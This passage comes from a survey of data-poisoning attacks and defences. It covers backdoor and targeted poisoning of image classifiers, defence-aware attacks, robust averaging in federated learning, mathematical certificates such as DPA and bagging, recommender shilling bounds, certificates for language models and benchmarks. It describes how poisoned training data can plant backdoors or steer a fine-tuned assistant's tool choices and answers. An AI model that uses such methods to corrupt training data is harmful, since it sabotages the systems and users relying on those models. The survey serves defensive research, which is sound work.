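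However, all these attacks make small changes to many pixels. Against attacks that use visible patches, the protection depended on the kind of patch used in training. Training with patches of random noise reduced the success rate of the checkerboard backdoor from 70% to 30%, but that of the logo backdoor only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other photographs reduced both rates to about 26%. If only the checkerboard had been tested, the two versions of the defence would have looked almost equally good.

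Geiping and colleagues also attacked their defence using knowledge of how it worked. The attacker normally computes the poison on a surrogate model, so they trained the surrogate with the same defence and settings. They found this was the best way to attack it. They also tried running the defence's simulated attacks while computing the poison, but this weakened the attack because it hid information the attacker needed. In the tests that retrained only part of a model, the attacker knew the exact defended model that the victim started from.

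The 0% success rate for gradient matching is stronger evidence than a test with a fixed recipe would be, because the attack took account of the defence. But it comes from only 20 attempts, and an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 20. Each attack also ran from a single starting point, mainly to save computing time, though Geiping and colleagues thought more starting points would help only a little. For MetaPoison, they downloaded existing poisoned datasets instead of computing new ones. Those datasets couldn't have taken the defence into account, so the fall from 69.5% to 10% was measured against a fixed attack.

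The defence is slow to test because it makes training much slower. Training a model took about four and a quarter hours with the defence, compared with 16 minutes without it. Accuracy also fell from 92% to 88%. A tester who trains many defended surrogates needs about 16 times as much computing time as for an undefended system. A real attacker also needs this extra time but may need to succeed only once.

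A designed attack can also overturn a favourable result for adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training had seemed to protect models from poison that lowers their overall accuracy, as long as they were trained on changes at least as large as the attacker's. In 2023, Wen, Zhao and colleagues designed poison that makes different classes look alike in the model's internal features (*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*). It substantially lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models that earlier poison had hardly affected. In recommender systems, researchers found in 2021 that adversarial training had made one recommender more sensitive to fake users, so training on one kind of disturbance evidently doesn't guarantee protection from another.

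### Noise and the number of patterns

Liu and colleagues' defence adds noise to every training image. One part, which they call "friendly", is the largest change the method can find that barely alters the model's output for that image, and it stays the same throughout training. The other part is random and changes each time the model trains on the image. The defence relies on small changes to a poisoned image being enough to spoil the poison's effect.

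The two kinds of noise together reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 75% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. The defence was also about seven times faster than that of Geiping and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues argue that a defence-aware attacker could account for the friendly noise but not the random noise, because there are too many possible patterns. If the noise either raises or lowers each of p pixels by a fixed amount, there are 2^p patterns. Even a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 1,024 pixels, allows about 10³⁰⁸ patterns.

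This argument overstates the attacker's difficulty. The poison has to work on average over the noise, and an attacker can estimate that average from a sample of noise patterns. If the effect of the poison varies between patterns with a standard deviation of σ, the average over n randomly chosen patterns has a typical error of σ/√n. With 100 patterns the error is σ/10, however many patterns exist. Liu and colleagues note that earlier attacks already coped with random cropping and flipping of images by including altered copies in the calculation.

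Random noise might still be a good defence if no poison within the attacker's limits works well on average over the noise. In that case, even an attacker with unlimited computing power couldn't do much harm. An experiment can give some evidence on whether this condition holds, but the number of patterns doesn't establish it.

Liu and colleagues ran such an experiment with Sleeper Agent, using 24 poisoned datasets for each version of the attack:

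| What the attack took into account | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5% | 21.5% (± 8.4) |
| Random noise | 80.3% | 31.1% (± 9.5) |
| Random and friendly noise | 79.1% | 30.5% (± 9.4) |

They conclude that the defence-aware attacks can't succeed, because the differences are within the margin of error. That is stronger than the data support. If the figures after ± are standard errors and the results are independent, the increase from 21.5% to 31.1% has a standard error of about 12.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to +34. The results are therefore compatible with no increase, but also with a success rate that more than doubled. They would have needed about 150 datasets for each version to reduce the standard error to 5 points. Even at the lower rate of 21.5%, the backdoor still worked about a fifth of the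 time.

Training length may matter as much as the attacker's knowledge. In another of their tests, apparently with longer training, the unmodified attack reached 31.2% against the same defence. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, also found that gradient matching succeeded against 25% of undefended models after 40 passes through the data and 45% after 200. A defence tested only with short training runs may therefore look stronger than it is.

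### Robust averaging in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model without sharing their data. Each device uses its own data to compute a change to the model's parameters, called an update, and sends this update to a server. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model, and sends the new model back for the next round.

An attacker who controls a device can poison its data or send the server a false update directly. Poisoned data can do harm only through the device's training procedure, while a false update can be any list of numbers, including lists that no dataset would produce. If an attacker controls the same devices in both cases, the worst false update is therefore at least as harmful as the worst poisoned data. A server that resists poisoned data on users' phones may still be vulnerable to phones that run altered software.

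Robust averaging limits how much a few devices can influence the result. Suppose eight honest devices send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for one parameter, an average of 1.0, and two dishonest devices each send −100. The ordinary average of all ten values is −19.2. A trimmed mean removes the two highest and two lowest values and averages the remaining six, which gives 0.92. Other rules take the median or, like Krum, select the update closest to its neighbours.

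The trimmed mean removed the extreme values, but it also removed the two highest honest values, so the result is still 0.08 too low. If the dishonest devices send random values, small errors like this vary in direction between rounds and tend to cancel out. An attacker who knows the rule can make them all go in the same harmful direction, across many parameters and rounds, which a test with random or extreme updates would not detect.

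Defences designed for dishonest participants relied on harmful updates being far from the honest ones. In 2019, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg's *A Little Is Enough* described an attack that exploits this by making only small changes, within the normal variation between honest updates. With less than a quarter of the participants under the attacker's control, it reduced the accuracy of an image classifier by 50% despite the defences.

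*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, 2020) attacked four averaging rules, including Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. The attacks substantially increased the models' error, although the rules' designers had claimed that the rules tolerated arbitrary behaviour by some devices. Such claims often come with a proof, but the proof may not guarantee an accurate model. Fang and colleagues also adapted two defences against poisoned data to federated learning, and found that one worked in some cases but neither was sufficient in general.

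### Who designs the attack

The people who design a defence often also design the attack that tests it. Their knowledge of the defence should help them find its weaknesses, but a successful attack would undermine their own paper, so they have little reason to keep trying after the first few attempts fail. Researchers who set out to break other people's defences have the opposite incentive. Their papers give convincing evidence that particular defences fail but, like the designed attacks on recommenders, can't show how common such failures are.

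Researchers vary greatly in how thoroughly they test their own defences. EPIC, a defence by Yang and colleagues, deletes training images whose effect on the model, measured by the gradient, is unlike that of any other image in their class. It reduced the success rate of standard gradient matching from 45% to 1%. An attacker who knew about EPIC would need poisoned images that aren't isolated in this way. Yang and colleagues argue that producing them would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, and they leave one possible method to future work. They did not test this argument, which concerns the same kind of assumption that Koh and colleagues' attacks had broken for simpler filters. The same three researchers did run defence-aware attacks when they tested friendly noise.

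Computing time is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. One of Koh and colleagues' attacks took 286 minutes to raise the error on Enron to 17%, while another took 27 seconds because it used a better formulation of the problem. With only the slower method, they could have spent days on a larger dataset without learning how vulnerable it was. They considered that method too slow to run on IMDB, where their other two attacks raised the error from 12% to 28% and 29%.

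Comparisons by competitors partly check a defence's reported results. Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each compared their own defence with that of Geiping and colleagues, and both found that the strongest version of the Geiping defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching to 0%. This makes it less likely that the original result was due to an error or a lucky choice of settings. But researchers can show that a new defence is faster or more accurate without designing a new attack on the old one, so such comparisons mostly repeat known attacks.

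A self-test is more informative when it reports how much an attack gains from knowing the defence. In a 2026 study of models that summarise text, a defence-aware attack reduced a detector's recall, the share of poisoned examples it caught, from 90.4% to 73.8%. The share that got through rose from 9.6% to 26.2%, so an attacker who needed 100 poisoned examples to get through would have to submit about 380 instead of about 1,040. A second check still flagged the poisoned models, but how much protection it adds depends on whether the attacker had also designed the poison to evade it.

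## Guarantees proved mathematically

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given output, or can cause more than a stated harm. It supplies the upper limit U in the inequality V_G ≤ V* ≤ U. The proof assumes that each poisoned example has as much influence as the system's structure allows, then shows that the total effect is still too small to change the output or exceed the stated harm. Because the proof does not depend on how the attacker chooses the poison, it covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has tried, whether they are generic, designed for the algorithm or designed for the defence.

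### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) derives one of the simplest certificates for a classifier. The method, DPA, splits the training data into k parts that don't overlap and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on each new input, and DPA outputs the class with the most votes.

A hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number, determines which part each example belongs to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder. The result depends only on the image, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part. If examples were instead assigned to parts in order, inserting one at the start would move every later one into a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort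 the examples in each part and fix the seed of the random number generator.

Suppose 100 models vote on a photograph, 70 for "dog" and 30 for "cat", and ties go to dog. One inserted or deleted example affects one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from dog to cat, which reduces the lead of 40 by 2. After m insertions or deletions, dog still has at least 70 − m votes and cat has at most 30 + m. The output stays the same as long as

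70 − m ≥ 30 + m, which means m ≤ 20

With 20 changes, the worst result is a 50–50 tie, which goes to dog. With 21, dog could lose 49 to 51. An attacker might not achieve this, since each poisoned example would have to reverse the vote of a different model, but the proof no longer rules it out.

In general, let n(c) be the number of votes for the winning class c. DPA breaks a tie in favour of whichever class comes first in a fixed list. The number of insertions and deletions that the output is certain to survive is

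ρ = ⌊ ( n(c) − max [ n(c′) + t(c′) ] ) / 2 ⌋

where the maximum runs over all other classes c′, t(c′) is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. In the example, t is 0 and ρ is 20. If cat came first in the list, it would win a tie, and ρ would be ⌊39/2⌋ = 19.

Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. A certificate for 20 changes therefore covers only 10 altered examples.

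The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the hash function. It covers an attacker who could, for instance, adjust the brightness of a poisoned image to place it in a chosen part. The proof also doesn't require a clean starting dataset. If a company's dataset already contains 20 planted examples and its models vote 70 to 30, the winner would have been the same without them.

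### Certified accuracy and its cost

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
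|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2, so a large certificate needs many models, which leaves less data for each. This does little harm on MNIST. With 3,000 models, each is trained on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time because the models make different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 raises the largest possible certificate from 25 to 125 but lowers the median from 9 to 5, because the models become so inaccurate that the votes are close.

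The certified budgets are small compared with those in most attack experiments. The 509 images are 0.85% of MNIST, and the nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10. Koh and colleagues used 3% against data filters, which would be 1,500 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also much lower with the vote, which was right 70% of the time, compared with about 92% for an undefended network in Geiping and colleagues' tests, though the networks differed.

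Training took about 13 hours on one graphics processor for the 3,000 MNIST models and 75 minutes for the 50 CIFAR-10 models. An operator can train the models in parallel but has to run all of them for every new input.

Guarantees can be much stronger when the type of change is restricted. If the attacker can change labels but not images, each model can safely learn from all the images and needs the labels of only its own part. For this case, Levine and Feizi reached a median certificate of 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, with 89% accuracy. On a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, they certified every correctly classified image, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. These guarantees apply to a dataset with images from a trusted source and labels from hired workers, but they don't protect against someone who can upload a new image.

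Vote-based certificates also cover backdoor attacks if adding the trigger wouldn't fool the system without any poisoned training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. A photograph with a trigger patch is a different input from the same photograph without it, and the models may vote differently on the two, so a certificate for the clean photograph doesn't cover the patched one. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) deals with backdoors specifically.

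Levine and Feizi's certificates also treat each test image separately, as if the attacker could poison the data afresh for each one. A real attacker must choose one set of poisoned examples, and the models whose votes must change may differ from one photograph to another. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes the largest number of predictions that one attack can change at once. This limit is more relevant to an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, while the separate certificate is the right one for someone who cares about only one photograph.

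### Bagging and overlapping parts

Bagging is an older technique that trains each model on a random sample of the data, so the samples overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it too has a certificate. Suppose an attacker alters 100 of 60,000 examples, and each model trains on 100 examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The chance that a sample contains no poison is

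(1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85

Poison can therefore change the votes of at most about 15% of all possible samples. If the leading class is more than 31 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, no set of 100 poisoned examples can reverse the result.

The operator can't train a model on every possible sample, so they train models on some of the samples and estimate each class's share of the vote from those. The certificate then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, and the remaining 0.1% is the chance that the estimate is wrong. That chance doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, and the operator can make the estimate more precise just by training more models. DPA needs no estimate because it counts all of its votes.

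Using bagging on MNIST, Jia, Cao and Gong correctly classified 91.1% of test images with a certificate against 100 inserted, deleted or altered training examples. According to Levine and Feizi, bagging's median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are smaller than DPA's. However, an altered example counts as one change in bagging's certificates and two in DPA's, so the certificate sizes aren't in the same units.

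Jia, Cao and Gong also proved that their threshold is the best possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. The certificate has to hold even for an algorithm that a single poisoned example can completely control, so it may be far too pessimistic for a particular algorithm. Finding out how pessimistic it is requires studying how that algorithm learns.

Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), extends DPA by using each example to train several models, which a fixed rule selects. In a simplified version, the models are arranged in a ring and each part of the data trains two neighbouring models. One poisoned example can affect two votes, but there are twice as many votes in total. If one of the two neighbours already votes for the runner-up, the attacker gains only one vote. Against DPA, whose models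 train on separate parts of the data, an attacker could always pick a model that still votes for the leader.

There may be little room to improve on these guarantees. If a model needs m examples to be accurate, a dataset of N examples is enough for at most N/m separate models, so DPA can certify robustness to at most N/(2m) changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poison any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the learner that needs the least data. That factor can still be large in practice, and the conjecture hasn't been proved in general.

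### Differential privacy and bounds on training

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set, but it also limits poisoning. A randomised training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. With k examples, the factor is at most e^(kε). If an undisturbed training run has a probability q of producing a model that mislabels a certain photograph, then under attack

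probability of mislabelling ≤ e^(kε) × q

Suppose q is 1% and the attacker adds 20 examples. If ε is 0.1, the probability stays below 7.4%. If ε is 1, the factor is about 485 million, so the limit is far above 100% and provides no guarantee. A useful certificate therefore needs a very small ε or very few poisoned examples. Training usually achieves a small ε by limiting each example's influence and adding noise, which lowers accuracy.

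The limit applies to the probability over many training runs, so any single run may still go wrong. It requires only one model instead of hundreds.

Another approach bounds how far poison could move a single model's parameters during training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) develops certificates of this kind for gradient-based training. Suppose a model with one parameter trains on batches of 100 examples, with a step size of 0.1 and each example's gradient limited to between −1 and 1. Altering one example changes its batch's average gradient by at most 0.02, so it moves the parameter by at most 0.002 in that step.

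The next step is harder to bound because the parameter may now have any value within a small range, and the gradients of the clean examples depend on that value. The program therefore has to track the whole range through every later step. If every value in the final range produces the same output, no allowed poison can change that output. But if the range has grown wide enough to permit any output, the certificate provides no guarantee, even if no real attack could reach most of those values.

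*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) brings certificates for poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning into one framework. Unlearning means removing an example's influence from a model already trained on it. All three depend on how much a model would change if a few training examples were different.

### Limits on average error

The limit that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published in 2017 is of a different kind. Instead of showing that a particular output can't change, it limits the model's average error, and it depends on a filter that removes examples outside a permitted region. Let θ̂ be the parameters that training chooses and n the number of clean examples. Then

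(1/n) × loss of θ̂ on the clean data ≤ (1/n) × loss of θ̂ on the clean data and the poison ≤ M

The first step holds because the loss on a poisoned example can't be negative. The second holds because training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss. M is the highest value that this lowest total can reach under any poison inside the permitted region. A program can compute an upper limit on M without knowing the attack.

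M limits the loss on the clean training data, so applying it to new data requires assumptions. The test data has to resemble the clean training data closely enough that a low loss on one means a low loss on the other. The filter also has to leave the genuine data largely intact, because discarding many typical examples would harm the model even without an attack. Finally, the region has to be fixed, because if the filter computes its centre from data that includes the poison, the attacker can shift the region, and the calculation has to account for this.

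Levine and Feizi point out that such a limit covers overall accuracy and doesn't guarantee the result for any specific input. The 7% limit for ones and sevens would allow 70 errors in 1,000 test images, and the attacker's chosen image could be among them. However, the budget in that test was 30% of the clean data, far larger than any DPA has certified on CIFAR-10. The limit is more useful to a company concerned about its average error rate than to one concerned about a single face or account.

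### How much of a recommendation list survives

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts bagging to recommender systems. It trains a separate recommender on each of many random samples of users, and each recommender votes for an item to recommend to a given user. The ten items with the most votes make up that user's list. Jia and colleagues prove that at least r of the ten items stay on the list when an attacker adds up to e fake users, whatever ratings the fake users give. The proof holds for any underlying recommendation algorithm.

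The number of fake accounts this method can tolerate depends mainly on the sample size. On MovieLens 100K, Jia and colleagues drew samples of 200 from the 943 users by default. If an attacker adds 11 fake accounts, only about 7.5% of the samples that include Anna are free of them. In the worst case, all the recommenders trained on the other samples vote as the attacker wants. The attacker can then divide 92.5% of the vote among ten items, giving each about 9.3%, while no genuine item can have more than 7.5%. The attacker's items fill the list, so r is zero for every user.

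With ten fake accounts, a genuine item could stay in the list only if almost all the untouched recommenders voted for it. For lists of ten, these settings therefore give no guarantee beyond a budget of about 1%. On the larger MovieLens 1M, with samples of 500, the same calculation gives a limit of 27 accounts, or 0.45% of the 6,040 users. Several of the optimised attacks on recommenders used budgets of 1% or 5%. Smaller samples would raise the limit but give each recommender less data to learn from.

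Without an attack, PORE was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender. With item-based recommendation on MovieLens 100K, users had rated 33.3% of the items PORE recommended to them, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender. On MovieLens 1M, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. However, this comparison used samples larger than the defaults: 300 users for MovieLens 100K and 1,000 for MovieLens 1M. With samples of 300, the limit on MovieLens 100K falls from ten fake accounts to six. Jia and colleagues found that sample size made little difference to accuracy without an attack, so the smaller default samples may not reduce accuracy much.

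PORE trains 100,000 recommenders by default. Jia and colleagues reduced this to 1,000 for a MovieLens dataset with ten million ratings because each recommender took longer to train. Their procedure also calculates the guarantee from clean ratings, but a site that may already have fake users doesn't have those.

More importantly for shilling, PORE doesn't limit how often the system recommends a promoted item. Even if nine of the ten items on every user's list were certain to survive, the attacker's film could take the tenth place on every list, a hit ratio of 100%. Jia and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and suggest that a certificate for it would limit the number of genuine users who see the promoted item. They proved their guarantee for an attacker who wants to make the recommendations worse in general.

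### Limits on influence and average distortion

Resnick and Sami designed the influence limiter and proved a bound on the distortion that a limited number of fake accounts can cause. The limiter restricts how much each account can affect predictions based on its reputation, which grows when its ratings agree with what people later think of the items. A new fake account therefore has little effect. To gain more influence, it must first supply some useful ratings, which offset part of the harm it can do later.

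New genuine users also start without a reputation, so the system discards some of the information in their ratings. According to IGERT, a US programme for training graduate researchers, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommender robust against n fake accounts must, in the worst case, discard about log n of the information from each genuine rater. Because the loss grows logarithmically, protecting against a million fake accounts loses only about twice as much information per rater as protecting against a thousand. This could still be a large loss on a site where most people rate only a few items.

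Yan and Van Roy, in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, limit the average change in a user's predictions. Their result applies to recommenders that predict a probability for each possible rating and are "linear", which means that the distribution learned from all the data is a weighted average of two others:

P(all) = (1 − r) × P(genuine) + r × P(fake)

Here r is the fraction of profiles that are fake, and P(genuine) and P(fake) are the distributions the algorithm would learn from each group alone.

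The proof needs only a few steps. For any series of n ratings, P(all) is at least (1 − r) times P(genuine), because the fake part can't be negative. The logarithm of the ratio P(genuine)/P(all) is therefore never more than ln(1/(1 − r)). The average of this logarithm under P(genuine) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence for the whole series is the sum of the divergences for the individual predictions, so dividing by n gives

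average distortion per prediction ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predictions is then at most √[ln(1/(1 − r)) / 2n]. If 10% of profiles are fake and a user has rated 22 items, the limit is just under 0.05, or about 0.2 stars on a five-star scale. The limit holds even if the attackers coordinate and know both the algorithm and every genuine rating. Yan and Van Roy suggest that a site could ask new users to rate a certain number of items before showing them recommendations.

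The bound offers much less protection to a single item. The total distortion over all n predictions has a limit that doesn't depend on n, and the attacker can put all of it into one prediction. With 10% fake profiles, the bound permits a shift of about 0.23, or 0.9 stars, for one film if the other predictions don't change. Yan and Van Roy say they offer no guarantee for individual products. Their measure also assumes that the user's tastes follow the distribution the algorithm would have learned from genuine data, so people with unusual tastes may see larger shifts.

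Nearest-neighbour algorithms don't share this protection. Yan and Van Roy constructed an example in which all genuine users agree and half the profiles are fake. Each fake profile copies a genuine one and fills in its missing ratings with wrong values. The genuine profiles that the algorithm selects as neighbours include ratings for everything the user has rated, so their fake copies match the user just as well and become neighbours too. However many items the user rates, half the predictions are off by a third and the root-mean-square distortion stays at about 0.24, whereas with a linear algorithm the distortion would fall towards zero as the user rated more items.

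Yan and Van Roy then tested three algorithms on ratings from 5,000 Netflix users, with fake profiles promoting half of 500 films and making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training data. The distortion of a linear algorithm and of an "asymptotically linear" one, which behaves like a linear algorithm when there is enough data, always stayed below the theoretical limit. The distortion of the nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded it. The linear and asymptotically linear algorithms were reasonably accurate but not competitive with Netflix's own system, which Yan and Van Roy attribute to not having tuned them for accuracy.

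This is the best support for ranking some model-based recommenders above nearest neighbours. According to Yan and Van Roy, recommenders based on PLSA and principal components are also asymptotically linear under certain assumptions about the data. But the ranking concerns average distortion over many items, so it doesn't show which algorithm better resists an attack that promotes one film.

### Certificates for language models

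A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This makes certification harder because changing one token alters the context for all later ones. The usual guarantee is also too strict for text, since many changes of wording are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between stability, where the attacker can't change the output at all, and validity, where the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output.

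Both use votes among models trained on separate parts of the data. Suppose 100 models choose the next token, with 50 votes for A, 30 for B, 15 for C and 5 for a harmful token H. If ties go to A, A still wins after any ten votes change, so the stability certificate is ten. An attacker needs at least 24 changes to make H win, because H has to overtake both A and B. Taking 22 votes from A and 2 from B leaves them with 28 each and gives H 29. The output is therefore valid against 23 changes, more than twice the number for stability.

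Ghitu and Wicker's largest test used an assistant that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with about a billion parameters on each part. For the typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant call a different tool of the attacker's choosing. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 models, so the models' votes must have been nearly unanimous.

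The assistant chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. A certificate guarantees only that the attacker can't change the answer, so it can apply to a wrong answer. Running all 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Ghitu and Wicker note that running them in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware. When they fine-tuned only the last three layers, the system was about six times faster, but the typical certificate fell to 163 changes and accuracy fell to 54%.

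The models probably agreed almost unanimously largely because all 500 started as copies of the same pretrained model. Their shared origin also means that the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. If an attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, every copy could carry the same flaw and the vote would give no protection.

The guarantees were shorter for models fine-tuned on people's preferences between pairs of answers. These experiments used 20 parts and three models with one to four billion parameters. Simple voting guaranteed an average of about the first six tokens of an answer against one change to the data, and half a token or less against nine changes. The guarantee against producing a particular harmful answer covered more tokens, 20 to 25 with one change and 8 or 9 with nine.

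Ghitu and Wicker obtained better results by certifying 100 prompts together. With nine changes, the guarantee against a harmful answer covered more than 20 tokens. The improvement comes from requiring the attacker to succeed on many prompts with the same poisoned data, as in Chen and colleagues' collective certificates. That requirement is reasonable if the attacker wants to corrupt a whole conversation, but one harmful answer may be enough to hurt somebody.

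### The gap between certificates and attacks

If an attack does little harm beyond the certified budget, the certificate might be too pessimistic or the attack might be weak. For example, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the nine changes in their certificates, with an existing attack that steers a model's answers towards a chosen topic or name, such as Tesla. The vote of 20 models still reduced the attack's success rate in every test, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%.

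They expected this, because certificates assume that a single example can completely control a model. That assumption is plausible for a model trained on 20 images of digits but much less plausible for one trained on thousands of examples. A certificate that used more information about how a model learns could therefore be less pessimistic.

But the attack wasn't designed for a system that votes. With 10% of the data poisoned, every one of the 20 models had probably trained on some poison, so splitting the data can't explain the protection. The vote may instead have suppressed words that each poisoned model produced only some of the time. If 20 independent models each produce a given word 40% of the time, more than half of them produce it at once only about 13% of the time. If an attack designed for this system raised each model's rate to 60%, the word would win the vote about 76% of the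 time, and the system would be easier to manipulate than a single model.

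## Benchmarks and what they average

Researchers usually report an attack's success rate under conditions they chose themselves. A benchmark runs several attacks or defences under the same conditions, which makes them easier to compare and can show how much the reported rates depended on the original conditions.

### Attacks outside their original settings

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the original tests of four attacks on image classifiers and then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision, the method used in Poison Frogs, alters a training image until the network represents it almost exactly as it represents the target image. A model that learns the altered image's label then tends to give the target the same label. Convex polytope alters several images so that their representations surround the target's. The other two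 attacks plant a backdoor triggered by a small patch.

The table gives success rates over 100 attempts with randomly chosen targets and classes. A dash means the original test already met the condition.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Common optimiser, images randomly flipped and cropped | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
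| ResNet-18, a widely used network | 4% | – | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 on a scale of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on a different set of images | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| A network the attacker didn't have | 4% | 16% | – | 2% |

Almost every change weakened the attacks. The exception was convex polytope, which reached a 100% success rate when the model was pretrained on different images. Flipping the target photograph horizontally reduced feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%. A published success rate can therefore overstate the danger to a system that uses a different network or training procedure.

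The low rates don't show that the altered systems were robust, because the attacks weren't redesigned for those systems. Schwarzschild and colleagues also computed the poison against several networks at once. With 250 poisoned images among 2,500, this raised feature collision's success rate from 17% to 69% on networks the attacker didn't have.

They then ran six attacks under common rules, with the same targets and only small pixel changes. In one test, they trained a model from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the data. Five attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth, gradient matching, succeeded 26% of the time on average, and 45% of the time on the network that the attacker had. Four of the five weaker attacks were designed mainly for fine-tuning a pretrained model, and one of them, Bullseye Polytope, reached 85% in that setting. A tester who left out gradient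 matching would have wrongly thought that training from scratch was nearly safe.

The share of poisoned data is also an incomplete measure of the attacker's budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%, reversing the ranking of the two attacks.

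### The average over targets

Even under fixed conditions, an average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Suppose an attacker wants a model to mislabel one of 1,000 images, and the success rates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Model | 100 most exposed images | Other 900 images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 92% | 12% | 20% |

An attacker who can choose any image would much rather attack B. But a benchmark that attacks 100 random images once each would produce 20 successes on average against either model, with the same margin of error. To tell the models apart, a tester has to attack the same images repeatedly. A random sample may also miss a small group of exposed images. If only 1% of images are exposed, a sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none.

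Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that success rates varied widely between attacks with the same method and budget. They used gradient matching to target 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to make the model give each photograph each of the nine wrong labels. They ran each of these 900 attacks eight times with a budget of 1%. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

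Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by its success on the hardest targets, since an attack that works only on easy ones is weaker than its average success suggests. The hardest targets are the worst case for the attacker, but for someone assessing a model's robustness, the worst case is the images that are easiest to poison, and the average understates the harm to them.

### Predicting which images are exposed

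Running enough attacks to find the exposed images is expensive, so Xu and colleagues looked for measures that they could calculate from clean training alone. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), records how consistently a model classifies an image correctly while it is still learning. They train the model M times from different random starting points, and check its prediction for the image after each of N passes through the data:

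EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N)

The idea is that an image whose predicted label keeps changing is close to the boundary between classes, so a little poison can push it across. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 training runs of 40 passes each, which gave 4,000 predictions per image. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on one photograph of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, or about five wrong predictions, and 99% of the time on another with an EPA of 0.0275.

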